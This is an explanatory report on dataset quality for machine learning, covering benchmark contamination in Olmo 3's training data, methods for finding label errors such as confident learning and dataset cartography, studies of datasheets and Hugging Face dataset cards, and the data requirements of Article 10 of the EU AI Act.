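Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the publicly available training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that match test questions in substance. A program converted all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data into lists of numbers that represent meaning, which took about two days on eight graphics processors. It then retrieved the training items closest in meaning to each test question.

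Two puzzles about trains can be closely matched but have different solutions, so the researchers used a language model to assess whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They labelled 190 pairs by hand to check its assessments. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had rejected. It also missed 30.4% of one kind of match in programming-contest problems, so the true number of matches is probably higher than reported.

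The search found a match for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the contest site CodeForces. Published decontamination methods, including those used for Olmo 3 and GPT-4, each removed at most 6.5% of the matching pairs.

These figures depend on a broad definition of contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training item is another function that does the same. Programmers often write such functions, so a model that learned from this example has arguably learned to program. The removal methods look for copied text, so their low removal rates are unsurprising.

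Spiesberger and colleagues have some evidence that such matches inflate scores. They estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items match a test question. When they fine-tuned models on data in which that share of items matched questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no match in the data. But they created these matches because they had found none for MuSR in Olmo's data, and the result may not carry over to the programming tests.

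At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, although the developers had run a decontamination program. As with GPT-3, finding the overlap required checking the data again after filtering. The developers have since fixed the error.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can test the model. One method relies on the order of questions in a test file being arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, so the chance that it ranks the published order above all of 99 random shuffles is 1%. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) reports such tests on five models and eight benchmarks, which found no evidence of pervasive word-for-word contamination. However, *Excess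 Separability* (2026) points out that the method can't detect paraphrases or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

### Finding wrong labels

A dataset can also teach the wrong thing because its labels are wrong. *Confident learning* finds likely errors by comparing each label with a model's prediction. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets:

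1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict labels for the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that class on examples labelled with it. Use this as the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. Count the confident disagreements. If the threshold for "cheetah" is 0.8 and a picture labelled "tiger" gets 0.9 for "cheetah", it counts as a probable cheetah with the wrong label.
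4. Use these counts to estimate the share of wrong labels, ρ.
5. Rank the n examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative, and flag the lowest ρn.

Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. They confirmed an average of 51% as errors, but the rate ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound recordings. Deleting every flagged example without this review would therefore have removed many correctly labelled ones.

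For ImageNet, experts also checked images that the program had not flagged, which allows a rare direct comparison of guided and unguided reading. Each expert spent an average of 67 seconds on an image, and each crowd worker spent 5. The table converts these times into errors found per hour of one person's work, assuming two experts or five crowd workers per image. It excludes the time experts spent resolving disagreements.

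| Images reviewed | Reviewers | Share with a label error | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Experts | 16.0% | 4 |
| Random, from the whole set (estimate) | Experts | 19% | 5 |
| Flagged | Experts | 41.4% | 11 |
| Flagged | Crowd workers | 42.2% | 61 |

Checking the images the program flagged found errors about twice as fast as checking random images would have. The advantage was larger for clear mistakes, where the program's suggested label was right and the original was wrong. These made up 17.7% of flagged images and 3.2% of unflagged ones. Many of the other errors were images that fitted both labels.

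But the program flagged only 11% of the images and, by the experts' standard, caught about a quarter of all the errors. Northcutt and colleagues first estimated that 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, then raised the estimate to nearly 20% after the experts checked images the program hadn't flagged.

*Dataset cartography* uses the course of training instead of a final prediction. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability p that a model gives to an example's label after each of E passes through the data. They then calculate two numbers:

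- confidence, μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ
- variability, σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with low values of both are hard to learn, because the model keeps assigning their label a low probability, and many of them are mislabelled.

To detect wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the changed ones from a model's confidence in each label. They then applied the classifier to the original data and relabelled small samples by hand, without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged rows were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

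However, the detector flagged only 31 of about 40,000 rows in WinoGrande. If 13% of the rest are wrong or ambiguous, it missed around 5,000 such rows. That estimate is rough because the sample was small, but it again suggests that a list of flagged rows can be accurate and still far from complete.

### Deleting flagged rows without reading them

A developer might delete the rows a program flags without reading them if the program's list is accurate enough. *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data* (Sweeney, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested this on MultiNLI. Sweeney compared dataset cartography, Cleanlab (a program for confident learning) and an ensemble of ten simple classifiers, which flagged a row if at least half of them disagreed with its label. She relabelled 102 flagged rows from each method by hand, then trained new models without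 any of the flagged rows.

| Method | Rows flagged | Sampled rows with wrong labels | Accuracy without the flagged rows | Accuracy without as many random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartography | 19,636 | 88% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| Cleanlab | 24,687 | 55% | 35.4% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble | 20,684 | 9.8% | 75.9% | 74.5% |

Cartography did best in the hand check, but the sampling gave both it and Cleanlab an advantage over the ensemble. Sweeney drew their samples from the 500 rows they ranked most suspicious, but drew the ensemble's from about 14,000 rows that it ranked equally. She was also the only person who relabelled the sampled rows.

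She also tested the new models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model trained on all the data got 60.8% of such pairs right. For models trained without the flagged rows, accuracy fell to 10.8% with cartography, 9.1% with the ensemble and zero with Cleanlab.

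The controls undermine this apparent warning against deleting rows unread. Deleting the same number of random rows lowered accuracy almost as much, to between 9% and 11%. Losing about 5% of the data at random should not lower accuracy that far. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a random third of MultiNLI and still reached 89.8% accuracy on the ordinary test, well above any of the retrained models in the table. Something else probably went wrong when Sweeney retrained her models. The Cleanlab model labelled every HANS pair as entailment, and its 35.4% on MultiNLI is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. That training run may have failed.

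Deleting apparent label errors still requires caution. If most pairs with many shared words are entailments, a model will learn to predict that label, and a correctly labelled exception will look like an error. Deleting such exceptions would strengthen the unintended cue. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard examples can be valuable even though many are mislabelled. A model trained on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a related test from another source, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the full dataset. A program that relies on the model's confidence can't easily tell a useful exception from a mistake, but a person who reads the pair about the doctors and the lawyer can see that its label is right.

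## What dataset documentation records and whether it helps

A person who reads a row of data can judge only what the row contains, and it often omits the variable behind a confound. Dietterich's photographs showed the insects and the bubbles, but not that the students had photographed each class separately. An X-ray may not carry the hospital's name, a sentence in SNLI doesn't include the instructions its writer followed, and a list of numbers doesn't identify the model that generated it. The people who collected the data knew these facts and can record them in documentation for later users.

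Dataset makers often don't fully document how they labelled their data. Paullada and colleagues cite research that found widespread gaps in how the makers of facial analysis datasets described their labelling of gender and race. Even a documented method can leave out something that matters. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following its published procedure, with pictures from the same period, the new collection had different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from the rule for combining several annotators' judgements into one label, which no one could have worked out by looking at the pictures. Changing how many annotators had to agree produced very different datasets.

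### What the formats cover

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has more than 50 questions, arranged by the stages of a dataset's life, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. They advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still change. This is good advice for avoiding confounds, because a team that notices an imbalance between hospitals only after collection has to discard data or collect more.

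Other formats overlap with this one. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed Data Statements in 2018 for language data, and suggested recording the native language and socioeconomic status of the people who label it. The Dataset Nutrition Label, from the same year, is a shorter summary that should help engineers check for problems while developing a model. Google released a data card, a lightweight datasheet, with its Open Images collection. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) combines items from several of these formats, including the team that gathered the data, its source, and the infrastructure and place involved. Those four items would have pointed to most of the confounds in the medical datasets.

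The table shows datasheet questions that could expose an unintended cue. The last column lists what the answer would need to contain.

| Question, shortened | A cue it could expose | What the answer would need |
|---|---|---|
| What equipment or procedure collected the data? | Differences between scanners; the example in SNLI's instructions | The device used for each label; the full instructions |
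| Over what period? | Bubbles in the alcohol | The dates for each class |
| If this is a sample, how was it chosen? | Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia | The rate at each hospital |
| Does the dataset rely on other datasets? | Children as the comparison group | The source of each label |
| What processing took place, and is the raw data available? | Image size in the skin collections | The original sizes, by source |

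Most of these answers need a breakdown by label, which Gebru and colleagues never request. They ask how subpopulations such as age groups are distributed across the dataset as a whole. A creator can therefore answer every question truthfully without revealing the cue. Gebru and colleagues also ask an open question about anything in the dataset's composition or collection that might affect future uses, but the answer could reveal the cue only if the creator had already recognised the problem. They acknowledge that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains and that creators can't anticipate every use or misuse.

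### A datasheet for the children's X-rays

Suppose a developer combines 500 chest X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and 500 of young children without it. Roberts and colleagues found this mistake in published studies. The details in the table below are invented, apart from the children's ages. The middle column gives answers that are true of the whole dataset, and the last column gives them separately for each label.

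| Question | Answer for the whole dataset | Answer split by label |
|---|---|---|
| What are the subpopulations? | Ages 1 to 90, average 32 | COVID-19: 19 to 90, average 61. No COVID-19: 1 to 5, average 3 |
| Does it rely on other datasets? | Two public collections | COVID-19: all from collection A. No COVID-19: all from collection B |
| What equipment was used? | Several X-ray machines | COVID-19: portable machines at six hospitals. No COVID-19: fixed machines at one children's hospital |
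| Over what period? | 2015 to 2020 | COVID-19: 2020. No COVID-19: 2015 to 2017 |

Someone who saw only the middle column might be pleased with the wide range of ages. The average of 32 doesn't show that half the patients are under six. The last column makes the problem obvious, even to a reader who has no medical training and hasn't opened an image. In G-AUDIT's terms, knowing a patient's age would remove all uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when the two labels are equally common.

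A developer who looked at the images might also notice the small chests and replace the children with healthy adults from a third collection. That would fix the age problem, but the hospital, the machine and the year could still predict the label. The datasheet lists these too, including differences between machines that nobody can see in the images. In this example, the datasheet is more useful than looking at the data, provided that someone answered its questions separately for each label.

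Documentation also has to be distributed with the data. If the developer publishes the 1,000 images in two folders named "COVID" and "normal", the next team can't fill in the last column. Gebru and colleagues note that many datasets are assembled from other sources, and that there is often no way to recover information about the people in them.

### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

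*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants had an average of 3.5 years' experience in machine learning, and eight were students. Each received a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior" on camera. They also received 171 photographs of faces, described as a random sample of the training data. Boyd had selected the photographs so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

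Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
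| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised a problem had a datasheet but didn't open it. The result favours datasheets, but it is weak evidence because there were so few people. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The difference was smaller for biased training data, the problem closest to the subject of this report. By Boyd's tally, which doesn't quite match the total in her text, five people with a datasheet and four without mentioned it unprompted. The datasheet came close to naming this problem, since it stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white.

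Only two participants, one in each group, were looking at the photographs when they first mentioned an ethical problem. Another had brought up a well-known project on bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs. After looking at them, this participant thought they were "almost uniformly distributed" and missed an imbalance that appears only when someone counts.

Participants' comments while reading the datasheet are more encouraging than the totals. One read that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Photobucket and reasoned, "whatever the demographics are for Photobucket, that's what I can expect in here". The same person and one other wondered how the creators had decided that each picture contained a face. If a face-detection program had made the choice, the dataset would contain only faces that such a program can easily detect. Browsing the pictures would be unlikely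 to prompt this question, because the difficult faces would be missing.

Boyd studied ethical problems in general, and none of the faults she planted was a feature that predicted a label. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many participants were probably already thinking about racial bias. It is therefore uncertain whether a datasheet would help someone spot a hospital marker or an overused word.

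A direct question may also help, and take less work than a datasheet. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one problem. Boyd suggests that companies could ask their engineers such questions at irregular intervals, because people who hear the same question at every meeting may start to answer no out of habit. For unintended cues, the question might be how else someone could guess the label.

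### What creators write down

A datasheet can help only if someone fills it in properly. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions taken from datasheets. They found that existing documentation was largely ad hoc and short-sighted, and that participants often had trouble supplying what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. This seriously limits the use of datasheets for detecting confounds, because the people who know that one clinic supplied all the cancer images may think it too obvious to mention.

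The practitioners also wanted as much of the work automated as possible. Gebru and colleagues oppose this because they want dataset creators to reflect on their choices and perhaps change them. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a program can break down age, source and image size by label more reliably than a person could, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as which students took the photographs on which day.

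Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, measured what dataset creators write in their documentation on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data. The site's template for a "dataset card" has five sections and 17 subsections. One subsection is for known limitations and gives annotation artifacts as its example.

In March 2023 the site had 24,065 datasets. Of these, 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any text, and they accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The study can't establish whether popularity leads creators to write better cards or good cards attract users.

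An unintended cue would be described in the dataset card's section on social impact, biases and other limitations, which is the shortest section. On the 100 most popular cards, it made up 2.1% of the text, while the descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. When creators did complete the section, they wrote 98 words on average. Some of these entries are useful, such as one in which the creator admitted that selecting posts by keyword and by user had introduced a bias.

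Gebru and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their questions at two technology companies. Product teams tended to avoid questions about legal and ethical matters when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. The researchers also acknowledge that a frank datasheet can expose a company to legal risk. The Hugging Face template puts bias and limitations together, which may be one reason creators write so little there, though they may also not know of any biases or limitations to report.

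Yang and colleagues identified sections by searching for the exact headings, so they would have missed a discussion of bias under a different title. They also checked only that a section had content, without assessing its accuracy. SNLI's creators could have filled in every section in 2015 without mentioning that the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone, because nobody had published that yet.

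Documentation can also record cues that others find later. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset has an erratum and recommend a new datasheet for each new version. A developer who downloaded SNLI today would learn more from one sentence explaining that classifiers can often predict its labels from the hypothesis alone than from an afternoon of reading sentence pairs.

Outsiders can also document a dataset when its creators did not. A "retrospective datasheet" for the text collection BookCorpus, cited in *Right the docs* (2023), uses the term "documentation debt" in its title for such missing records. Dodge and colleagues documented C4 in much the same way. Anyone with the files can count websites, dates and duplicates years later, but the files don't contain what the creators left out, such as the documents that C4's filter removed.

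### What European law will require

In the European Union, examining training data is about to become a legal duty for some developers. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. General-purpose language models have their own chapter of the Act. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices for managing their data, which must deal with:

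- how they collected the data and where it came from
- how they annotated, labelled and cleaned it
- what they assume the data measures
- possible biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The short summary at the top of the page omits that qualification.

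Article 10 requires developers to carry out an "examination" for bias, but it doesn't require a person to read or look at examples, so using a program alone could be enough. The article also sets no sample size, names no statistical test and doesn't mention comparing labels across sources. The duty covers only some unintended cues. Developers would have to look for biases such as a classifier's reliance on chest drains, which could endanger patients, but probably not for a language model's tendency to mention goblins.

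A careless examination could miss the problem with the children's X-rays. Article 10 allows developers to meet its representativeness standard with a combination of datasets. The combined collection includes both adults and children, and both sick and healthy people, so a summary of the whole could look acceptable. A careful examiner would have to split the data by label to see that it contains no healthy adults, and would then object.

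Some of these checks require sensitive information, such as patients' race when testing whether race is linked to a diagnosis. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

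The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. It will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit how the article applies to some of these products if existing product rules protect people at least as well.

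Official standards could settle what counts as an adequate examination, because a system built to one is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules of the EU AI Act. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development.
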